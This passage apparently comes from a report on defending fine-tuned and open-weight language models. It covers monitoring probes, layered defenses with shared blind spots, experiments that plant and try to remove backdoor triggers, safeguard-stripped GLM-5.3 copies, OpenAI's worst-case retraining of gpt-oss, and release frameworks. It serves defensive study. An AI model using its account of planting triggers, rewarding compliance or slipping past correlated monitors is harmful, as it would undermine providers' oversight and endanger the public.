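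There is now a fair amount of evidence about simple probes on small and medium-sized models (up to 32 billion weights), but little about the probes that companies use. The main results for the Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI probes come from the models each team built them for. A provider shouldn't assume that its probe's published detection rate applies to a customer's fine-tuned model until it has tested the probe on that model.

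### Whether the operator wants the monitor on

Monitoring works only if whoever runs the model wants the monitor on. A fine-tuning service can meet this condition even when the customer is dishonest, because the provider still runs the checks on its own servers after the customer changes the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can generally monitor their use centrally. Someone who has deliberately removed the model's refusals has no reason to switch on a filter.

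Some operators can't use every kind of monitor. A company that builds a product on a closed model can run its own text filter on the prompts and answers, but it can't run a probe because the provider doesn't share the activations.

Operators also have a financial reason not to run a monitor, since it uses computing power and turns away some paying customers. If Anthropic's older design added as much to the cost of running a model as the original version did, about 24%, the newest one would add less than 1%. That removes one of the better excuses for leaving a monitor off, but it doesn't give an operator who profits from the requests a monitor would block any reason to turn one on.

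## Combining defenses when the provider keeps the weights

A provider that fine-tunes a closed model for its customers can harden the model, screen the training data, constrain the training run, audit and repair the result, and monitor every conversation afterwards. It can also see when these defenses fail. If a customer's model starts giving harmful answers, the provider can tighten a filter, close the account or stop serving the model without the customer's agreement, whereas a developer that has published its weights can't recall the copies.

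Acting against misuse is harder when thousands of people share one account, as when a company resells access to a model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe a partial solution from November 2026. Companies can attach an anonymous user identifier to each request, so that Google can trace a violation to one person and is less likely to cut off the whole project.

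A provider that keeps the weights can accept that each defense will miss some cases. How much protection it gets from combining defenses depends on whether they miss the same cases.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three defenses each miss 10% of harmful cases, and harm occurs only if all three miss. If their misses are independent, the share that gets through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If all three miss the same cases, 10% get through, the same share as with one defense.

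Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together 100 million times less often than a single technique that fails 1% of the time. If their failures coincide perfectly, the ten together fail ten times as often as the single technique.

Real defenses fall somewhere between. For two defenses that each miss a share p of cases, with a correlation ρ between their misses,

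P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, this is 1% when ρ = 0 and 3.7% when ρ = 0.3.

A small shared blind spot can cancel most of the benefit of layering. Suppose 1% of cases defeat all three defenses, and their other misses are independent. Each defense still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 9.1% of the remaining cases. The share that gets through is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.011

That is about eleven times as much as with full independence. A fourth defense with the same blind spot could never bring the figure below 1%, but one that missed 30% of all cases, independently of the blind spot, would bring it down to about 0.3%. Dung and Mai likewise conclude that, when setting research priorities, a less reliable technique can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions.

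These calculations treat harmful cases as random draws, but an attacker searches for cases the defenses miss. A provider that keeps the weights can see this search. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker would need about 690 attempts for an even chance of getting through, compared with about seven if the chance were 10%. Almost every failed attempt would give the provider a reason to close the account.

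### Which defenses are likely to fail together

Two defenses tend to fail together when they rely on the same evidence or the same assumption. Dung and Mai compared seven general alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three techniques that fit easily into standard training, including training on human judgments of answers, had almost all their weaknesses in common. Dung and Mai judged four of the seven vulnerable to the broad misbehavior that fine-tuning on insecure code can cause. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover defenses made for fine-tuning, but the same reasoning applies to those.

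Hardening methods probably combine poorly with one another. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) sorts fifteen of them into just two strategies: stopping the model from learning harmful behavior, or making such learning damage the whole model. Combining methods can also have mixed effects. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combined Vaccine's approach with Booster's. Before any attack, every version it tested refused all harmful requests. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, the combination produced the safest text, as rated by OpenAI's moderation model, but refused only 20% of harmful requests, compared with 50% for Booster alone.

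AsFT and Safe LoRA act at different stages but use the same projection, so a harmful change in the permitted directions would get past both.

If a provider uses the same moderation model to screen uploads and check answers, a private code that hides harmful content in the training file will probably hide it in the answers too. An activation probe is a better second check, because the probe built by Youstra and colleagues detected nearly all the encoded requests that a moderation model missed. But Cao and colleagues found that a frozen probe placed just before the answer tends to miss the requests that a fine-tuned model no longer refuses. A separate text classifier is less likely to share this weakness.

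Auditing the data also complements auditing the weights, because the auditing agent by Egler and colleagues could find the kind of hidden trigger that defeated the weight comparison by Bao and colleagues.

An early defense can help by keeping a later one within the conditions where it works. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues tested SaLoRA, which restricts LoRA updates to directions intended to preserve safety, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, the model refused 99% of harmful requests. When 5% of the examples were harmful, it refused only 16%, compared with 4% after ordinary LoRA. SaLoRA therefore needs an earlier step to remove most of the harmful examples. A data screen might do this, but the survey did not test the two together.

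### Attacks from one stage, defenses from another

The same survey includes five experiments that pair an attack on one stage of a model's lifecycle with a defense from another. The experiments used Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with one to four billion weights. The versions labeled "Instruct" had received safety training, and the others had only pretraining.

In two experiments, Li and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests. They then tried to remove it with Antidote, which prunes weights, or with Safe LoRA. The table shows the percentage of 50 harmful requests that the model failed to refuse when the trigger was present.

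| Model | Antidote, before → after | Safe LoRA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% |

Antidote clearly helped one of the five models. On Llama-3.2-3B, it also raised compliance without the trigger from 4% to 88%, so the repair left the model less safe than the attack had. Safe LoRA did less damage, but its smaller improvements could be noise. Before any repair, the same kind of attack on Llama-3.2-3B succeeded 64% of the time in one experiment, 74% in the other and 96% elsewhere in the survey, so a drop of 10 or 12 points is weak evidence of improvement. The trigger had barely worked on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so there was almost nothing to repair.

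The third experiment applied Safe LoRA to a malicious add-on before merging it into a model. The attack's success rate fell by about four points at most and stayed at 87% or higher. Only the Qwen results are informative, because the Llama model had refused at most 2% of the test requests before the merge and so had almost no safeguards for the attack to remove. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had refused at least 98%.

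In the fourth experiment, Li and colleagues tried to detect the planted trigger with BEAT, which checks whether an input changes how the model responds to a harmful request. At a 5% false-alarm rate, BEAT caught at most 2% of the inputs that contained the trigger. Its developers had reported an average AUROC of 0.996 on safety-trained models with seven or eight billion weights. In the survey it reached 0.74 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but only 0.04 on the version without safety training, where it nearly always ranked inputs with and without the trigger the wrong way round. BEAT depends on the model refusing harmful requests when no trigger is present, so a provider that fine-tunes safety-trained models should expect better results than these.

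The fifth experiment hardened three models with Vaccine and two other methods, then planted triggers in a part of the network that none of the methods protects. The triggers worked at least 98% of the time in all nine combinations of model and defense. However, they made the model misclassify the sentiment of a text, while the hardening methods are designed to preserve refusals. The result shows a gap in what the methods cover, but it is only weak evidence of how well they preserve refusals.

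A defense can make a model more vulnerable to attacks it wasn't designed to stop. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-1B, Vaccine raised the success rate of a direct weight-editing attack from 21% to 40%.

Li and colleagues conclude that a defense built for one stage rarely handles attacks from another. Their five experiments support this, with the reservations above, but are much weaker evidence about combinations because none used two defenses at once. The survey describes Vaccine as complementary to Lisa, which alternates between customer data and safety examples during training, but the tests it cites for this did not include Vaccine. The experiments also used models far smaller than most that commercial providers fine-tune. Size could affect the results in either direction, since one kind of attack failed completely on these models after earlier work had reported it as highly effective on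 larger ones.

### What each layer costs

Independence helps a provider catch attacks but increases the number of honest customers it turns away. If three defenses each wrongly block 1% of honest jobs, and their errors are independent, together they block

1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

If all three made the same errors, they would block only 1% of harmless jobs. A provider can block fewer harmless jobs by requiring alarms from at least two of the three. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall to about 0.03%, but the share of harmful jobs that get through rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. For most services, a sensible compromise is to check a job more closely if it raises one alarm and block it automatically only if it raises two or more.

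Defenses that change the weights can also make the model less capable, by an amount that is hard to predict. In the weight-editing test, Vaccine cut Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at sorting news articles from 32% to 13% but slightly improved Qwen3-4B's. A separate monitor doesn't affect the model's ability, but it makes the system less useful when it wrongly blocks answers.

A customer whose training job takes hours will hardly notice an audit of several minutes, but a person waiting for an answer may notice a delay of a second or two. This favors thorough checks before deployment and fast ones during conversations.

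Privacy is harder to trade off against monitoring, because the provider can't check prompts it can't read. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, authorized employees may assess flagged prompts, and customers can lose access for repeated or severe abuse. Google Cloud stores the prompts for up to 90 days, and customers' own encryption keys don't protect them. Customers with a master agreement are exempt from this logging by default, and others can request an opt-out. In *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google Cloud promises not to train on customers' data without permission, but customers who want Google to retain nothing have to take several steps themselves.

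A hospital or law firm may have excellent reasons to opt out of monitoring, but each exemption removes a layer that could have caught misuse, and a dishonest customer would have a strong reason to ask for one.

### Who still offers fine-tuning of closed models

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning. It first stopped new organizations from creating jobs, then cut off existing organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). Active customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, according to the company's notice, which a customer posted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

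OpenAI gave falling demand as its reason. In an email that Sawers quotes, the company told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". The quoted passages don't mention safety. The choice of models was already narrow. A participant in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, complained that customers could train only versions of GPT-4.1 on example answers and only o4-mini by reinforcement learning.

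The decision will stop customers from creating new fine-tuned models on OpenAI's platform, but the existing ones will still need monitoring. Prompting will be enough for some customers. Others may move to another provider or to open-weight models, which they can fine-tune without any provider monitoring them.

Google currently offers the broadest fine-tuning options among the large providers of closed models. Its release notes list supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, as generally available for several Gemini 3 models, most recently Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, 2026. The notes from September 30 to November 23 announce no fine-tuning for the newer Gemini 4 models. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a second method, available for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Running a fine-tuned model from Gemini 3 onwards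 costs 1.5 times as much as running the original.

Microsoft still had customers for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini when OpenAI withdrew, but it closed fine-tuning of both models to anyone who had not signed up by March 31, 2026. It promised to keep GPT-4o training open until at least the end of September 2026 and to serve the resulting models until March 31, 2027. The training may have ended since. In May, Microsoft also made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 available to approved customers. Microsoft says its service also fine-tunes open-weight models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B. Its controls on open-weight models provide less protection, because a customer it turns away can train the same model elsewhere.

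Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers fine-tuning through Bedrock. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova models, several open-weight Llama models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. VentureBeat reports that Nova Forge, a product for deeper customization, works only with Nova models.

Customers can still fine-tune closed models, but mostly smaller or older ones. Whatever the providers' reasons, this limits the damage when every defense fails, because a fine-tuned model is little more capable than its base model.

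The spread of reinforcement fine-tuning creates a new difficulty for these layered defenses. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains* (2025) describes training from a small set of prompts and feedback on the model's answers. In Google's version, the customer writes the function that scores those answers. Screening for harmful example answers doesn't help here because the customer supplies none, and a customer could pair harmless-looking prompts with a scoring function that rewards compliance. The provider would have to examine the scoring function and the answers it rewards during training, whereas Egler and colleagues tested their auditing agent on datasets of examples.

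## What still works once the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model, and may also lose most of its defenses. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without a monitor and decline any repair, so the only safeguards that reach every user are those the developer built in before release. A capable person can undo those too, with modest resources. If this reasoning is right, a developer deciding whether to release a model should treat its safeguards as already gone.

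### How far each step holds

The first step is nearly certain for people who run a model on their own computers. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, shows how much they can leave out. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training are in the weights, so screening and monitoring protect a downloaded copy only if whoever runs it sets up similar systems.

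In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which describes early work on encrypting weights. This could eventually ensure that a model runs, or accepts changes, only after an authorized decryption step. Nobody has demonstrated it at the scale of a frontier model, and a model that needed permission to run would lose much of what makes open weights useful.

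The second step is true of safeguards on the model but leaves out defenses elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for work on screening orders for synthetic DNA and on patching software faster. Someone running a model stripped of its safeguards can't switch these defenses off. They reduce the harm the model's answers can do, though they don't make it refuse anything.

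The argument's third step is strongest when a model knows something but refuses to explain it. TamperBench's attacks made all 21 of its models highly harmful, including the hardened ones. The step is weaker for subjects that a developer filtered out of the pretraining data, because adding the missing knowledge takes more effort. The dispute over *Deep Ignorance* leaves it unclear how much more.

### Hosts that monitor and hosts that don't

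Many people who use open-weight models never have a copy of the weights. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 377 gigabytes even at four bits each. That is far more than the memory of an ordinary home computer, so most users need a host. A careful host can monitor and repair a model much as the provider of a closed model can, so the first step of the argument fails for that host's customers.

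According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's license requires the largest hosting companies to pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. Companies that only build the model into specific features of a product are exempt, as are services that pass requests on to another host. The size threshold is too high for any European company of normal size to reach. The review could improve security at a few very large hosts, but it doesn't apply to a small company that serves a stripped version.

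In September 2026, Gizmodo reported that one such company, a startup in Palo Alto, had launched a model based on GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. SC World reports that customers can use it through a web browser or an API. The company's co-founder argues that defenders need a model that will imitate attackers, so that they can "move as fast as possible". That may be true of some customers, but the service also removes the need for technical skill or expensive hardware.

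Hosting therefore protects people who are content with a careful host, but has little effect on people who look for a lax one. It is still easier to regulate than downloads, because a company that sells access has customers, payment records and an address that a government could use to find it.

### Whether size protects a model

A larger model takes more computing power to modify. Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models requires so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This is plausible for teaching the model new abilities. Removing refusals takes less work, and GLM-5.3's size did not prevent it for long.

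*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, describes several versions of GLM-5.3 with their safety restrictions removed. Hugging Face had taken one down in early October, about six weeks after Z.ai was due to publish the weights. The publisher of another claims that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. In September, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed, and it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

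Larger models are harder to strip of their protections, but size seems to do more to limit who can run a stripped model than to prevent anyone from making one. Stripping also matters more for larger models. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a protected model and a stripped one grows with model size.

### What cooperative users gain

Most people who fine-tune open weights don't want to remove safeguards, so they can benefit from safeguards published with the weights. According to Concordia AI and Z.ai, a released filter can prevent accidental misuse, deter unskilled attackers and give other developers a starting point for building their own protections. The hospital that trains a model on its records could run such a filter on its own machines and also repair the model after fine-tuning.

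These benefits depend on the hospital hearing about problems and acting on them. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the hospital keeps running the old one until someone there decides to replace it, and may then have to fine-tune again.

### One stripped copy can serve everyone

The main reply to these objections is that one capable person can remove a model's safeguards for everyone. Concordia AI and Z.ai distinguish four groups: ordinary users who don't modify weights, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organizations with resources comparable to a model developer's. They conclude that how these groups interact matters more than what any one of them can do.

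A small calculation shows what this means for hardening. If people decide independently, and m is the average number who would strip and publish a given model, the chance that nobody does is about

e^(−m)

Suppose that m is 50 for an ordinary model. Hardening that deters 90% of these people reduces m to 5, and the chance that no stripped copy appears is still only 0.7%. If it deters 99%, m falls to 0.5 and the chance rises to 61%. A defense can stop nearly everyone who tries it and still have almost no effect on what is available to download. (It may delay the first stripped copy, which has some value if others use the time to prepare.)

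The supply of derivatives has grown quickly. In May, a public radio report on WYSU (2026) put the number of models on Hugging Face stripped of their safeguards by one popular method at over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Uploaders choose the tags, so this count can include repackaged copies and miss untagged models. That probably explains much of the difference from 10a Labs' count of 3,471 originals up to March.

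The labels seem to be accurate. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, describes a pilot test of how models handle requests related to terrorism. In that test, open models stripped in this way had almost no guardrails left.

Hugging Face could make these copies harder to find. Its content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, and the derivative it removed in October was advertised as a tool for offensive hacking. But other derivatives with similar descriptions remain, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

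A general-purpose model without refusals is a harder case, since it may not have been designed for an attack. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip models themselves, but he distinguishes that from distributing stripped models to anyone who wants them. His distinction seems right, because removing the listings wouldn't stop a skilled attacker but would make it somewhat harder for an ordinary user to get a stripped model.

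### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

A developer that can't count on its safeguards can remove them itself, try to make the model as dangerous as possible, and decide whether to release it based on the result. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which used the larger of the two gpt-oss models and covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI that improves itself, but the team considered the model too far from that ability to need testing.

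The team imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate the attacker, the team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on the same system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

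Training that rewarded compliance reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% and preserved the model's general abilities. The model was OpenAI's own and had its latest safety training, so the result is good evidence for the third step of the argument. For biology, the team then added specialist data and practice with a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 practice hacking challenges from competitions, with access to a computer terminal.

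The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help creating a known biological threat.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because refusals disappeared | Little or no gain |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the rest | Worse on every test |
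| Compared with other open-weight models | Generally the most capable, by small margins on most tests | Not compared |

In outside tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open-weight model. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gains in cybersecurity mostly to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but they would be conspicuous on a live system.

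According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after this training. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

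This is much better evidence for a release decision than a refusal rate, but it has limits, several of which the team acknowledges. The team used fairly little training data and simple tools, and did not try to restore the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out. The filter removed only about half of several biology datasets, which may be why gpt-oss still did as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that filter.

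GLM-5.3 gives another reason for caution. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai made the model entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, more than doubled, from 24.4% to 54.4%. OpenAI's extra training had barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but the two results don't conflict, because Z.ai has far more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined. A worst-case test therefore applies to the training methods and budgets of its time, while the weights stay available as methods improve and budgets grow.

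### What later open releases reported

Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use their approach. It doesn't seem to have become routine, since Bengio and colleagues still listed pre-release testing for deliberate retraining as a research priority in July 2026.

Thinking Machines, an American startup that released its first model, Inkling, that month, has explained its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The paper describes how the company assessed Inkling and a smaller version, starting from the judgment that neither was among the most capable frontier models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company published Inkling's full weights but held back the smaller model's until after testing.

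Z.ai's reported checks on GLM-5.3 differed from OpenAI's. The company published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and had selected security partners evaluate it. Benchmarks measure what a model can do as built, which is a weaker test than trying to make it more harmful. Anthropic's results for a copy without safeguards came in September, after the weights were public.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

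Staged release lets a developer learn from real use before it makes an irreversible decision. Casper and colleagues describe it as partial access that lets developers watch for unexpected uses and change their plans. Thinking Machines adds that the stages must move quickly because what defenders learn from one model soon goes out of date.

Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 because of the model's skill at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It first gave the model to selected security partners in controlled environments, then offered wider access through its own services. The weights were due about two weeks after the launch. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in Z.ai's own tests, slightly ahead of the best closed models. On ExploitBench it was well behind them, scoring 54.4%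 compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI later wrote the risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a disinterested observer. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. The list helps defenders if the projects' maintainers can fix the flaws before attackers use the model to find them.

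Two weeks is a short time for that, and many organizations take longer just to install an existing fix. Z.ai also gave an approximate date for the weights at launch, which suggests it had largely decided to publish them before the evaluation was complete. A staged release protects the public much more if a bad result can stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead chosen a lasting restriction, requiring organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

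### Green, yellow and red zones

Concordia AI and Z.ai turn this kind of judgment into a procedure. A developer assigns each model to one of three zones before release.

| Zone | What the developer has found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for stripped or maliciously retrained versions | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow their effects |
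| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with additional measures | Restrict or stage access, for example through an API or to vetted researchers |
| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular danger, such as biological threats | Suspend the release and reassess |

A model's zone depends on where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do after a well-resourced actor has fine-tuned it, and how resilient society is. The first three increase the risk, and the fourth determines how much risk is acceptable. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore become acceptable next year if better defenses are in place by then. Publication increases the risk from the first two, so Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

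The green zone has the right standard because it applies to the stripped version that people will be able to download. The yellow zone is harder to apply. Measures such as identity checks and API filters work only while the developer controls access, so a model that is tolerable only because of them stops being tolerable once its weights are public. A yellow model should therefore be fully released only if something learned or done in the meantime, such as fixing the flaws it can exploit, has moved it into the green zone.

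The framework combines the four considerations by overall judgment, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. It was up to Z.ai, which had a commercial interest in releasing the model, to decide whether that was broadly acceptable when anyone could remove the model's safeguards.

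A developer can't undo a mistaken decision to publish a model's weights. OpenAI could withdraw its flawed GPT-4o update, but it can't recall gpt-oss. A developer that is unsure can keep a model closed and publish the weights later. Concordia AI and Z.ai accept that if a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, everyone else has to respond.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If an open-weight model only matches what is already cheap and easy to get, publishing it adds little risk, even if the model could be used for harm. This argument was a large part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to the others.

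The choice of closed models for comparison is more debatable. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most help an attacker could get by working around o3's safeguards. But if those safeguards usually work, few attackers get that much help from o3, and an open-weight model with slightly lower scores could give most attackers considerably more help than they had before. The risk an open release adds therefore depends partly on how well the safeguards of closed models work.

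How much risk a model adds also depends on who the attacker is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify the attacker before they test, including details such as expertise, money and time. A model might help a novice a great deal but give a government laboratory nothing new. Zhang also notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

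A series of releases can add up to a danger that comparing each model with the previous best would miss. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 15 points above today's best open-weight model, and each release improves on the previous best by three points. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the fifth release reaches the dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. The dangerous level may be closer than the word "marginal" suggests. Zhang points out that the best open and closed models of 2025 scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological threats.

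### The case for openness

Open weights have substantial benefits, including some for safety. Researchers can study a model's internals and check its developer's claims. A hospital can keep patient data on its own machines, and people can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. Most of the research on hardening, repair and probes described in earlier sections needed open weights.

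Defenders also benefit directly from open weights. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to deal with an attacker after a commercial frontier model had refused to help. A refusal that hinders an attacker can also hinder the victim, who has less time to find an alternative. Zhang doubts that defenders will have the advantage overall, since an attacker needs to succeed only once while defenders have to protect everything. That is a fair worry about the short term, but defenders still need such tools.

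Both sides of the public debate have commercial interests. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, Microsoft organized a July 2026 open letter in favor of open weights, which 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI signed later. A few weeks afterwards, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His post linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3, a competitor's product. Signing the letter and giving this warning are compatible if OpenAI objects to particular capabilities and not to open weights in general.

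When American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026, it did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit on any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, without their safeguards, did so on an average of 20. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued that releasing the weights of a model at that level posed few risks, but that releasing one with advanced hacking abilities would be a disaster for everyone, including China. GLM-5.3 appeared the following month with a much higher ExploitBench score than Kimi K3, so the judgment that the risk was low, though reasonable in July, may not have applied for long.

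Open-weight models lag closed models by a short time, and the gap seems to be shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Similarly, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable at hacking as a closed model from February.

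Outputs of closed models can also help train open ones. Some researchers suspect that this is how GLM-5.2 improved so quickly, according to Note's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a summary of an Axios story. Keeping one set of weights private therefore delays the spread of a capability more than it prevents it. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, defenders have about that long to prepare after a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, unless open-weight developers choose to wait longer.
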